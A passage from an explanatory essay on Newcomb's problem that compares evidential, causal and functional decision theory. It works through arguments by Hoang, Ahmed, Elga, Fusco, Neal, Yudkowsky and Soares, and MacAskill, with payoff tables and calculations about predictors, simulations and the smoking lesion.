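A coarse reading can have the same effect if the agent's state is far from the border between the one-box set and the two-box set. Every state compatible with the reading then leads to the same choice, so no lawful history combines that reading with the other choice. Such a history exists only if the compatible states include some from each set.

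Even when the laws stay fixed and the reading allows both choices, the expected payoff of each choice depends on which alternative histories we consider. A probability-weighted average over all lawful histories in which the agent makes a given choice gives EDT's values, which favour one-boxing when R is 0.9. If we consider only histories with the actual reading, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, which matches CDT.

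The first kind of average depends on how much the predictor knows that the agent doesn't. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a predictor who has all the agent's data and more. From these data it calculates a probability ω that the agent will one-box, and it puts the million in the box with probability ω. Let m be the agent's own probability of one-boxing. The agent doesn't know ω but should expect it to equal m on average. Writing E[ω²] for the expected value of ω², the agent's probabilities for the million are:

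- Given one-boxing: E[ω²]/m
- Given two-boxing: (m − E[ω²])/(1 − m)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

(E[ω²] − m²)/(m(1 − m))

The numerator is the variance of ω, which measures how much the agent thinks the extra data could change the prediction. If m is 0.5 and the agent thinks ω is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51, the difference is 0.0004, which is worth $400. That is less than the $1,000 in the transparent box, so two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation. If ω is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the difference is 0.04, worth $40,000, and one-boxing is better. The difference is zero with no extra data and 1 for a predictor who knows the choice exactly.

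These expectations are ordinary conditional expectations of the kind EDT uses, although Hoang calls them counterfactual. A supporter of CDT would still say that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, however much the predictor has read.

### A bet on the distant past

Nobody knows how to build a predictor that reads the complete initial state. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* shows that a simple bet can raise the same problem without such a predictor. Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P, which states that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

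| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true, so she is also certain how each bet will turn out. If she takes Bet 1 by raising her hand, the ancient state of the world must have led her to do so, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2 by lowering it, P is true and she wins $1.

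CDT nevertheless recommends Bet 1. P is about the distant past, which Suzie can't affect. If p is her probability for P, the two bets have these expected values:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is. But Suzie can win $10 only if she raises her hand when the past and the laws of nature determined that she would lower it. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting $1 at 10 to 1 that the laws will fail, even though Suzie is certain that they won't.

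P serves as a perfect forecast, but nobody has to make it in advance. Given determinism, Billy can settle the bet just by watching what Suzie does with her hand.

One could object that the table includes two impossible outcomes, winning $10 and losing $10. Without them, Suzie only compares a loss of $1 with a win of $1. Ahmed replies that CDT can't leave them out, because it evaluates each act by what would happen if Suzie performed it, even if the past and the laws of nature rule that act out.

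A supporter of CDT might also point out that an infallible predictor puts two-boxers in the same position, and that many people still think two-boxing is right. Ahmed replies that everyone he has asked prefers Bet 2, including supporters of CDT, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend Bet 1. Many sensible people also believe in determinism, whereas only someone with very odd beliefs would think that a supernatural predictor had filled a box.

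Causal decision theory (CDT) also recommends a losing bet if the laws of physics are partly random. Suppose a different fact about the past, Q, has an 80% chance of being true if Suzie lowers her hand and a 20% chance if she raises it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. On average, people who raise their hand lose 20 cents and people who lower it win 20 cents. CDT still recommends raising it, because that pays $2 more whether Q is true or false. Q therefore acts like a predictor that is right 80% of the time (R = 0.8).

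### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) extends the challenge to a class of decision theories, including ones that nobody has proposed yet. He uses two cases based on Ahmed's. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. The agent thinks D is more likely true than false. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises a hand.

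In the first case, the agent bets on the laws. Raising a hand wins 1 point if D is true, and keeping it down wins 1 point if D is false. Since D is probably true and the agent can't influence it, it seems obvious that the agent should raise a hand.

The second case is like Newcomb's problem. The agent gets M points if H is true, whatever they do, and T extra points for keeping the hand down. M corresponds to the million and T to the thousand. The agent can't influence the year 1900, so anyone who two-boxes for causal reasons should keep the hand down.

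Elga's proof covers every theory that values an act by its average payoff, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that they perform the act. EDT and the main versions of CDT all do this, but they differ in how the supposition changes the probabilities. The table shows the probabilities such a theory might assign.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
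| Supposing the hand goes up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing the hand stays down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definitions. If D is true, the hand goes up when H is true and stays down when H is false.

1. Raising the hand is the better bet on the laws only if a > d + f.
2. Keeping the hand down is better in the second case only if M(a + b) < Md + T. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b can't be greater than d.
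3. Together, these give a > a + b + f, so b + f would have to be negative. Probabilities can't be negative, so no theory of this kind gives the expected answer in both cases.

Suppose, for example, that D has a probability of 0.8 and the agent treats the laws as fixed, so D keeps that probability whether the agent supposes that the hand goes up or that it stays down. If the agent supposes that it goes up, D is true only if H is true, so H must have a probability of at least 0.8. If the agent supposes that it stays down, D is true only if H is false, so H can have a probability of at most 0.2. The probability of H therefore depends on which act the agent supposes, so the agent can't treat H as fixed too.

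Elga supports CDT himself. He thinks one could viably give up any one of the three assumptions (the two verdicts and the averaging rule), but he wishes he didn't have to choose.

### Ways to answer Elga

Elga describes one response, inspired by Dorr and Barry Loewer, that keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On this view, the agent should raise a hand in the second case as well. Ideas from statistical mechanics give some independent support for treating counterfactuals this way. This response wouldn't necessarily lead to one-boxing in an ordinary Newcomb problem, because the past could differ in microscopic details without changing anything the predictor had read.

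*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) instead proposes a version of CDT for such cases that, as Elga explains, leaves out combinations of acts and circumstances that are inconsistent with the laws. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the only remaining outcomes are losing $1 and winning $1, so Suzie should lower her hand. Under this rule, how the predictor works could affect what the agent should do. If it only sorts people into groups, all four combinations of forecast and choice are lawful, and two-boxing still yields $1,000 more. If the laws guarantee that its forecast is right, only two combinations remain, and one-boxing wins $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing. Elga notes that the rule alone isn't meant to handle the bet on the laws.

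Williamson and Sandgren offer two further repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One adds impossible worlds to the standard theory of counterfactuals. In such a world, the past and the laws could both stay the same even though the agent acts differently. The other redescribes the problematic cases using terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world.

Joyce responded to Ahmed in 2016 by questioning whether these cases involve a decision. If D is true, one of the agent's apparent options is physically impossible, though the agent doesn't know which. Joyce therefore advises the agent to consider only the possibility that D is false. This advice is similar to Mackie's remark about idle questions, but it applies only to bets whose prizes depend on the laws.

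Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep both verdicts that Elga shows conflict. She treats the laws as a predictor and points out that agents' probabilities change while they deliberate. Elga's proof uses the same probabilities for both cases, but the two cases offer different prizes, so the agent's probabilities may change differently in each.

Fusco illustrates this with two towns in New Jersey. A nearly infallible predictor left $10 in Hoboken if the predictor forecast that the agent would go there, or $15 in Secaucus if the forecast was Secaucus. Let q be the agent's probability of going to Secaucus. Causal decision theory values Secaucus at 15q dollars and Hoboken at 10(1 − q) dollars. If q starts at 0.25, Hoboken is worth $7.50 and Secaucus only $3.75. But if the agent gets on the bus to Secaucus, q rises, and once it passes 0.4 Secaucus is worth more.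 On Brian Skyrms's standard account of deliberation, an agent who starts at 0.25 would settle on Hoboken. Fusco allows either choice, because each looks best to an agent who has become sure of making it.

In the bet on the laws, an agent who leans toward raising a hand becomes more confident that the laws predicted this, and therefore that H is true. In the second case, the agent leans toward keeping the hand down and becomes more confident that H is false. The two choices then depend on different probabilities, so Elga's first two steps no longer refer to the same numbers.

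If the agent faces both cases at once, the prizes add up. Let k be the prize for a correct bet on the laws. Keeping the hand down is better no matter what is true only if T is greater than k. Otherwise, the agent has to weigh one prize against the other, and CDT could recommend either choice.

However, a difficulty remains within the first case even if the probabilities change between the two cases. Suppose D has a probability of 0.9 and the agent is almost certain to raise a hand. H then has a probability of about 0.9 or more. If the agent imagines keeping the hand down while the past stays the same, D will probably be false in the imagined world, because D and H together guarantee a raised hand. Keeping the hand down therefore seems at least as likely to win the bet as raising it. To avoid this, the agent apparently has to let the past vary in the first case.

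Fusco thinks her approach doesn't have to say whether the past or the laws would have been different. She often uses a very accurate human predictor, Dolly, as a stand-in for the laws. But Dolly could be wrong without any law failing, so an agent can hold Dolly's forecast fixed and consistently imagine acting against it. The agent can't do the same with the laws, because a law that yielded a false prediction wouldn't be a law. Elga's proof therefore threatens CDT's treatment of an ordinary, fallible Newcomb predictor less than its treatment of bets on D and H.

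### The view from constructor theory

Physics traditionally describes the world in terms of initial conditions and laws of motion. Constructor theory is an approach to physics that instead describes it in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* argues that the traditional description misleads people about Newcomb's problem. The paper's version of the problem replaces the agent with an automaton whose goal is to get as many puppies as possible. If the predictor forecasts that the automaton will open both boxes, it puts one puppy in each. If it forecasts that the automaton will open only box A, it puts three puppies in A and one in B.

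The automaton gets three puppies if it opens only A and two if it opens both. But once the boxes are sealed, the two together always hold one more puppy than A alone. Someone who considers only the sealed boxes and what happens afterwards will therefore think the automaton should open both.

The proposed solution takes into account how the boxes were filled. The predictor simulated the automaton, and the simulated automaton's choice determined how many puppies went into A. The real and simulated automata reason identically, and neither can know which one it is. Since the boxes might still be empty, both should open only A.

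This works only if the predictor uses a simulation. The original description gives the predictor perfect knowledge of the initial conditions and laws, which it could use in other ways. For example, if the automaton's choice depended on one cell of Rule 90, the predictor could calculate that cell with Lucas's theorem, without creating a simulated automaton.

The argument for opening both boxes fails in this case because it includes the state of the boxes but omits the state of the automaton. Initial conditions and laws are not really the problem. The complete initial state includes the automaton's program as well as the puppies, and every lawful initial state with three puppies in A also contains an automaton that will open only A.

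According to the same page, predicting someone who creates new knowledge while deciding requires a simulation that is just as creative, because nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it. Not even a simulation could perfectly predict a choice based on a quantum measurement.

A predictor can sometimes forecast a creative person's choice by inspection without knowing what new ideas the person will have, so the claim about creativity isn't true of every choice. For example, someone who already has a dozen good reasons to one-box might invent an original argument for one-boxing. A predictor who knew the earlier reasons could forecast one-boxing without anticipating the new argument, much as Lloyd's wife could forecast his lunch without following his thoughts about the menu.

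## Near-perfect prediction, simulation, and what to choose

The automaton that wanted puppies had a reason to open only one box, because it might have been the simulated automaton. People would have the same reason if their predictor simulated them, so it matters whether a predictor could almost always be right without simulating them. Neal thinks it could not, because an R of 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts and surroundings.

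### Why near-perfect accuracy might need simulation

David Lewis wrote in 1979 that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation". He said someone could predict whether he would take his thousand by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his situation, and seeing whether it took the thousand.

Aaronson makes the stronger claim that predicting the choice is "you-complete". The term is modelled on others such as "P-complete", and implies that anyone who can predict this choice can also predict the agent's other choices. An agent could base the choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A predictor would therefore need something like a copy of the agent to be reliable no matter what the agent based the choice on.

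*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) gives a similar argument. Many human actions are easy to predict, but any part of a person's memory might affect a difficult choice. Neal thinks that anyone who wants us to take Newcomb's problem seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation.

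In his 2026 paper, Neal also explains why statistics would stop being enough. Adding more attributes makes the groups narrower and the forecasts better, but only up to a point. If the attributes include the strengths of individual connections between brain cells, nobody in the predictor's data will closely resemble the agent. The predictor would then have to work out what this particular brain will do. Neal notes that small events could tip the choice, such as an old memory happening to surface or a pencil lead breaking during a calculation.

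### How many agents waver?

Some agents would one-box whether or not the pencil broke. Neal's examples limit a predictor's accuracy only if enough agents waver.

If inspection reveals every firm agent's choice but the predictor has to guess the waverers' choices, an R of 0.9999 is possible only if at most two in 10,000 agents are waverers. If the predictor can tell which way the waverers lean and predicts 90% of their choices correctly, the limit rises to ten in 10,000.

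Real people probably waver more often than that, judging by how many survey answers Park and colleagues' participants changed within two weeks. But someone who answers a survey carelessly might still be firm about a choice involving a million dollars.

A predictor can also choose whom to invite. Neal's conditions require some careful thinkers and some people on each side, but nobody has to be wavering. For example, a predictor could invite only philosophers who have each defended one answer in print for 30 years, and forecast that they will choose accordingly. It might be right nearly every time without measuring anyone's brain.

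But if these philosophers guessed that the predictor had read their work, the two-boxers among them would know that the opaque box was empty, just as Cassandra's philosophy student did. A valid Newcomb problem would need agents who are unaware of their own firm dispositions. Nobody has identified a trait that reveals such dispositions, but Neal's argument doesn't rule one out.

Wavering also limits what simulation can predict. Suppose that of 10,000 agents, 9,000 are firm, the choices of 900 depend on details the predictor could measure, and the choices of the other 100 depend on details it could not, perhaps because of the no-cloning theorem.

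| | Firm agents | Waverers with measurable details | Waverers with unmeasurable details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | |
| Correct forecasts by inspection | 9,000 | 450 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Correct forecasts by simulation | 9,000 | 900 | 50 | 0.995 |

Simulation is much better here, but still well below 0.9999. The predictor can reach that figure only in a population where almost nobody's choice depends on unmeasurable details. Neal expects that, for some people, a simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the real person.

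His claim is therefore plausible for people picked at random, because many of them may waver for reasons that no statistical method could capture. But there may be no method at all that would reach 0.9999 for them. His claim is much less secure for a carefully selected population.

### Agents that can be copied

If the agent is a program on an ordinary computer, simulation is easy. Neal points out that the predictor could copy the program's state and run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine. The forecast would be perfect as long as nothing from outside, such as live video, reached the real program. Engineers design digital computers so that their contents can be copied, so the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent this.

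Neal doesn't count this as the standard problem, in which the agents are human. He also thinks it's unclear whether running a conscious program twice with identical inputs would produce two conscious beings or one.

A predictor that can copy a program could, for some programs, prove from the code what they will choose and always be right without running the copy. So near-perfect accuracy doesn't always require simulation, and Neal's argument depends on what human deliberation is like.

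A low R doesn't rule out simulation either. In a footnote to his 2006 paper, Neal imagines a predictor who runs a highly accurate simulation but has a careless assistant. If the assistant fills the box wrongly 10% of the time, R is only 0.9. These mistakes don't depend on what kind of person the agent is, so no agent has reason to think it is especially likely to beat the predictor.

### Could the model lack a mind?

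Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states work together, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts is itself a conscious being.

A predictor might not need that much detail. If an agent decides by adding up the digits of their phone number, a predictor can easily forecast the choice with a pocket calculator. The calculator repeats the steps that settle the choice, but hardly anyone would think it has a mind. A model of an agent who weighs one argument against another, and might be swayed by a memory, would have to include far more, though it might still leave out most of what the person could think, feel or remember.

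Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, has discussed how to model people without creating new ones. He proposed looking for a test that identifies some models as definitely not persons. The test could reject many models that aren't persons, as long as it never passed one that is. It would help a Newcomb predictor only if some model that passed was also accurate enough to predict the agent's choice.

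One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2019 forum post by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that a predictor may be able to forecast an agent accurately without explicitly simulating them. The commenter adds a possible answer, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. This answer is more convincing for a model that gets everything about the agent right than for one that only has to predict a single yes-or-no choice. Krumm and Müller's conjecture would give the answer some support if it applied to human deliberation, but it is about copies of a program's states and doesn't address whether those copies are conscious.

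Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that works just like a person but has no experiences. Neal thinks if the simulation were a zombie, the agent would know she was not the simulation and should treat the forecast like one based on groups. CDT would then recommend two-boxing.

However, a zombie that worked exactly like her would reason the same way, conclude that it was conscious and therefore real, and take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. The real agent would be right that she was real, but she would leave with only $1,000.

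### If the agent might be the simulation

Now suppose that the simulation is conscious and that nothing in its experience distinguishes it from the real agent. An agent deliberating in front of the boxes can't tell which of the two she is. Neal says he wrote a paper on this idea about 20 years before his 2006 article, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson and the blogger Count Iblis described the idea independently in 2005.

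If the agent is real, her choice determines which boxes she takes. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real opaque box. In Neal's payoff table, all the money goes to the real agent.

| The agent's choice | Agent is real; simulation one-boxes | Agent is real; simulation two-boxes | Agent is the simulation; real agent one-boxes | Agent is the simulation; real agent two-boxes |
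|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer better in every case, so CDT has to weigh the cases by their probabilities. The gain from one-boxing doesn't depend on what the other version of the agent does. If s is the probability that she is the simulation, her average gain from one-boxing is:

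s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

Neal takes the odds to be even. With s = 1/2, the gain is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, so CDT recommends one-boxing. It continues to do so as long as the formula gives a positive number:

1. s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000
2. s × 1,001,000 > 1,000
3. s > 1/1001

An agent who thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation should therefore one-box, even according to CDT. This requires no backward causation, because the simulated choice happens before the predictor fills the box.

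EDT also recommends one-boxing, but with a gain of $999,000 × R, which is nearly twice as large when R is close to 1. Neal notes that there are two versions of the agent in this situation. EDT's gain is larger because it also counts the other version's choice, which is likely to be the same. If each version gains $499,500 by one-boxing, the total is $999,000.

These figures assume that any mismatch between the forecast and the choice comes from the simulation. Suppose instead that a careless assistant fills the box wrongly 10% of the time. Then one-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 10% to 90%, which adds $800,000 to the expected payout, and CDT's average gain at even odds falls to $399,500.

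### Whether the simulation would care

The simulation never receives any money, and its existence presumably ends soon after it chooses. CDT recommends one-boxing only if the simulation wants the real agent to be rich. If it doesn't care, the agent's choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, so she should decide as though she were real, and CDT again recommends two-boxing.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care about the real agent, because its thoughts are nearly identical to the real agent's and it can't be sure that it isn't the real agent. He also argues that people change from minute to minute, so somebody who cared only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembled them, would have no reason to care about their own future. An agent who planned to give the money to charity would want the charity to receive it whether the agent was real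 or simulated.

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thinks people plausibly do have selfish values of this kind and could reason that only the case in which they are real matters. But the simulation would need to care only a little about what the real agent receives. If it values each dollar the real agent receives at k dollars, then at even odds of being real or simulated, one-boxing is better when k × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means k > 1/1000.

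### Agents who only suspect a simulation

Neal assumes that the agent knows how the predictor works. An agent who knows only that the predictor has an excellent record might assign probability c to its having run one conscious simulation of her, and 1 − c to its having used inspection instead. To find s, she has to decide how to account for there being two versions of her if the predictor ran the simulation.

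Philosophers disagree about a similar question in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some philosophers say 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake. Others, including Neal, say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

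Applied to Newcomb's problem, the reasoning behind each answer gives a different threshold:

- With the reasoning behind 1/3, s = c/(1 + c), and CDT recommends one-boxing if c is above 1/1000.
- With the reasoning behind 1/2, s = c/2, and CDT recommends one-boxing if c is above 2/1001.

So CDT would recommend one-boxing even if the agent had only a 1% suspicion that the predictor used a conscious simulation, provided that the simulation would care about the real agent. CDT usually recommends two-boxing, but this requires the agent to be almost certain that she is not a simulation.

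### Several simulations

A predictor with imperfect measurements might run several simulations that differed at random, and forecast the choice most of them made. Neal works out what an agent should do if there are three simulations. Each one's choice then affects the forecast only if the other two disagree, so an agent could sometimes take the extra $1,000 without much risk of emptying the box.

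The best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. Neal uses this trivial gain to argue against treating the real agent and the simulations as one person who must always make the same choice, because randomising could never help if they always chose alike.

### The smoking lesion

If the predictor only inspects traits, the agent knows she is real. One-boxing then costs her $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Neal thinks this is right and compares the situation to a well-known medical problem.

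In the smoking lesion problem, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. People with the lesion have a 99% chance of developing fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. The chance of avoiding cancer is then about 10.8% for smokers and 89.2% for non-smokers. A simple application of EDT gives smoking an expected value of $109,000 and not smoking $892,000. But smoking has no effect on the lesion or the cancer, so each person is $1,000 better off smoking. Neal knows of no one who thinks the agent should refrain from smoking.

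Supporters of EDT usually answer with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT also recommends it. Neal thinks this may be too clever, and suspects that people see smoking as the right choice because they are already thinking causally.

He also constructs a case in which the defence doesn't work. Everybody craves cigarettes equally and knows about the lesion, which affects how people make decisions. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule such as CDT, while people without it tend to follow one that leads them to refrain. The agent can't tell from her craving whether she has the lesion, and gets evidence that she does only by deciding to smoke.

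Neal reports that Ahmed considers a lesion of this kind absurd. A realistic lesion would also lead people who had never heard of it to smoke, and for them EDT and CDT recommend the same thing. Neal replies that we can imagine a society in which everyone has heard of it.

He would still smoke. He says that if people who reasoned well got cancer more often than people who reasoned badly, nobody could protect themselves by reasoning badly. This version is also closer to Newcomb's problem, where all the agents want the money and know the rules, so one-boxers must differ from two-boxers in how they reason.

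### One forecast for everybody

Neal connects the lesion to Newcomb's problem through an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people would one-box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. The agents know that either 80% or 20% of people would one-box, but not which.

An agent who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. The box is 80% likely to be full if she one-boxes and 20% likely if she two-boxes. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is therefore $800,000, and that of two-boxing is $201,000.

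In the impersonal problem, everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers therefore can't use the philosophers' taunt "why ain'cha rich?" against them, as they can in the standard problem.

A supporter of EDT can reply that one-boxers are richer on average in the standard problem. But when the predictor forecasts from group membership, they are richer only because they more often belong to groups that the predictor favours. Within any one group, two-boxers still get $1,000 more on average.

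### Pollock's gene and Ahmed's reply

The philosopher John Pollock told a story in which the predictor uses a gene. People with one variant tend to one-box and get the million, while people with the other variant tend to two-box and get an empty box. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent can take a genetic test, which is free in one version and costs $500 in another.

Pollock claimed that an agent who knows the result should take both boxes, whatever the result is. He concluded that she should also take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for information that wouldn't change her choice.

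Ahmed disputes the inference from what the agent should do when she knows what is in the box to what she should do when she doesn't. Her choice is evidence about the contents before the test, but gives her no new evidence after it. These are different decision problems for EDT, so one-boxing can be rational before the test and two-boxing after it. Anyone who dismisses this change in evidence because the causes are the same is already assuming that EDT is false.

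Neal grants that Pollock's argument does not persuade Ahmed and many other one-boxers, but he thinks EDT gives clearly irrational advice about paying for such tests. He says that when the lesion affects how people decide, EDT seems to recommend paying to learn whether one has the lesion and then smoking either way.

Whether EDT recommends paying depends on what the agent already believes about herself. Suppose R is 0.9 in Pollock's story and she is sure she will one-box if she doesn't take the test. She is then already 90% confident that the box is full. If paying isn't itself evidence about her gene, paying $500 and taking both boxes is worth $900,500 on average, compared with $900,000 for one-boxing, so EDT recommends paying.

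If she is undecided and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the test followed by two-boxing is worth only $500,500. One-boxing without the test is worth $900,000, so she would refuse the test even if it were free. A supporter of EDT can accept both results, but they are awkward for anyone who thinks information is valuable only if it might lead to a better choice.

Pollock says that if the two variants of the gene are equally common, a rational two-boxer will receive $501,000 on average. Neal objects that this is not a Newcomb problem, because a rational two-boxer would no longer expect the opaque box to be empty. For it to be one, the gene would have to predict the final choice even of people who think carefully.

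Neal prefers to imagine a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, books, food and relatives. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. An agent couldn't trace all the ways these facts might be connected with her choice. Neal thinks this uncertainty tempts people to one-box, even though they would see that two-boxing was better if they knew the connections.

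### How functional decision theory treats the predictor

FDT is a third option, on which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it partly because an agent who follows it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

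To show that a predictor differs from a lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding contracts. She would sign the one that commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the forecast, since it makes her much more likely to get the million. But she would refuse the one that commits her not to smoke, because it wouldn't make cancer any less likely.

The contract test also distinguishes between kinds of predictor. A contract to one-box would change the forecast of a predictor who examined how the agent was going to decide, but not the forecast of one who looked only at her height.

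Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, to distinguish "subjunctive dependence" from coincidence. If both are working, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs are different and neither affects the other. This is subjunctive dependence, because both results depend on the same mathematical function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

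An FDT agent imagines the forecast changing along with her choice if the forecast depends on her decision procedure in this way. She doesn't imagine the lesion changing, because the lesion isn't the result of working out what she will decide.

A forecast made by inspecting an agent can depend on the agent's decision procedure in the way FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. A predictor who proves from a program's code that it will one-box has found the output of its decision procedure without simulating the program. If the output were different, a sound proof couldn't have reached that conclusion. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing, because without a simulation, no simulated choice could affect what is in the box.

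Forecasts based on height or nationality don't seem to depend on the agent's decision procedure in this way. Her height would be the same whatever that procedure recommended, so FDT recommends two-boxing.

Group records are harder to classify because the predictor's data may include people who reason as the agent does. Suppose 5% of the people sampled from her group use her decision procedure, and the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for her equals the share of the sample who one-boxed. If the procedure led to one-boxing instead of two-boxing, that share would be five percentage points higher, and so would the probability that the box is full. That increase is worth $50,000 in expectation.

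Let d be how much more likely the box is to be full if the procedure outputs one-boxing than if it outputs two-boxing. FDT recommends one-boxing if d × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, if d > 0.001.

| Predictor's method | Does the forecast depend on the agent's decision procedure? | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious simulation | Yes | One-boxing, if the simulation cares about the real agent | One-boxing |
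| Proof from the agent's code | Yes | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
| Records of people who partly reason alike | To some extent | Two-boxing | One-boxing if d > 0.001 |
| Height or nationality alone | No | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |

### MacAskill's objection

In his September 2019 critique of FDT, MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to represent the agent's decision procedure. It could rely on the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Or it could paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will find it hard to leave that box behind.

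MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting the choice are like these, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. FDT's supporters could accept that, but he thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the original case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

The objection is strongest for moderately accurate predictors, which can rely on such clues. If Neal is right that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation, FDT still recommends one-boxing against Nozick's almost infallible predictor. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* accepts two-boxing in the other cases. If the predictor rewards people for being Scottish, the agent can't become Scottish by one-boxing, and might as well take the extra $1,000.

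MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose a physical process S, like the lesion, makes some people likely to one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone looks at S and puts the money in the box if S shows that the agent will one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT would then recommend one-boxing, and finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much.

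The same commenter doubts that FDT would switch. S existed before the agent decided, and looking at S doesn't make it depend on her decision procedure. If this is correct, a predictor that reads a gene or a lesion gives FDT no reason to recommend one-boxing, however clever the predictor is.

MacAskill also gives a version in which S itself gradually becomes more complicated, until it resembles a predictor that reasons about the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

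The commenter replies that good decisions often change abruptly. If one hotel's price rises a cent at a time, a traveller will at some point switch to a cheaper one. CDT also switches abruptly when the probability of being the simulation passes 1/1001.

In both cases, the options are almost equally good at the point where the advice changes, so choosing the wrong one loses little. The same is true of FDT if d rises gradually past 0.001. But if a process either counts as carrying out the agent's decision procedure or doesn't, one-boxing could jump from being worth $1,000 less than two-boxing to being worth nearly $999,000 more. The hotel example doesn't make a jump of that size any more plausible.

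Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. This suggests that the dependence changes gradually, but they don't explain how to measure it. They also concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a decision procedure giving an output that it logically can't give. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, considers this one of the main challenges for FDT.

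MacAskill doubts that there is any objective fact about whether two processes carry out the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of positive results and leaves it off negative ones. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculator is doing the same sums as ours in a different notation, but if the sign has its usual meaning, it is calculating something different. Likewise, a predictor's computer could count as carrying out the agent's procedure under one interpretation but not under another, and FDT would give different advice in each case.

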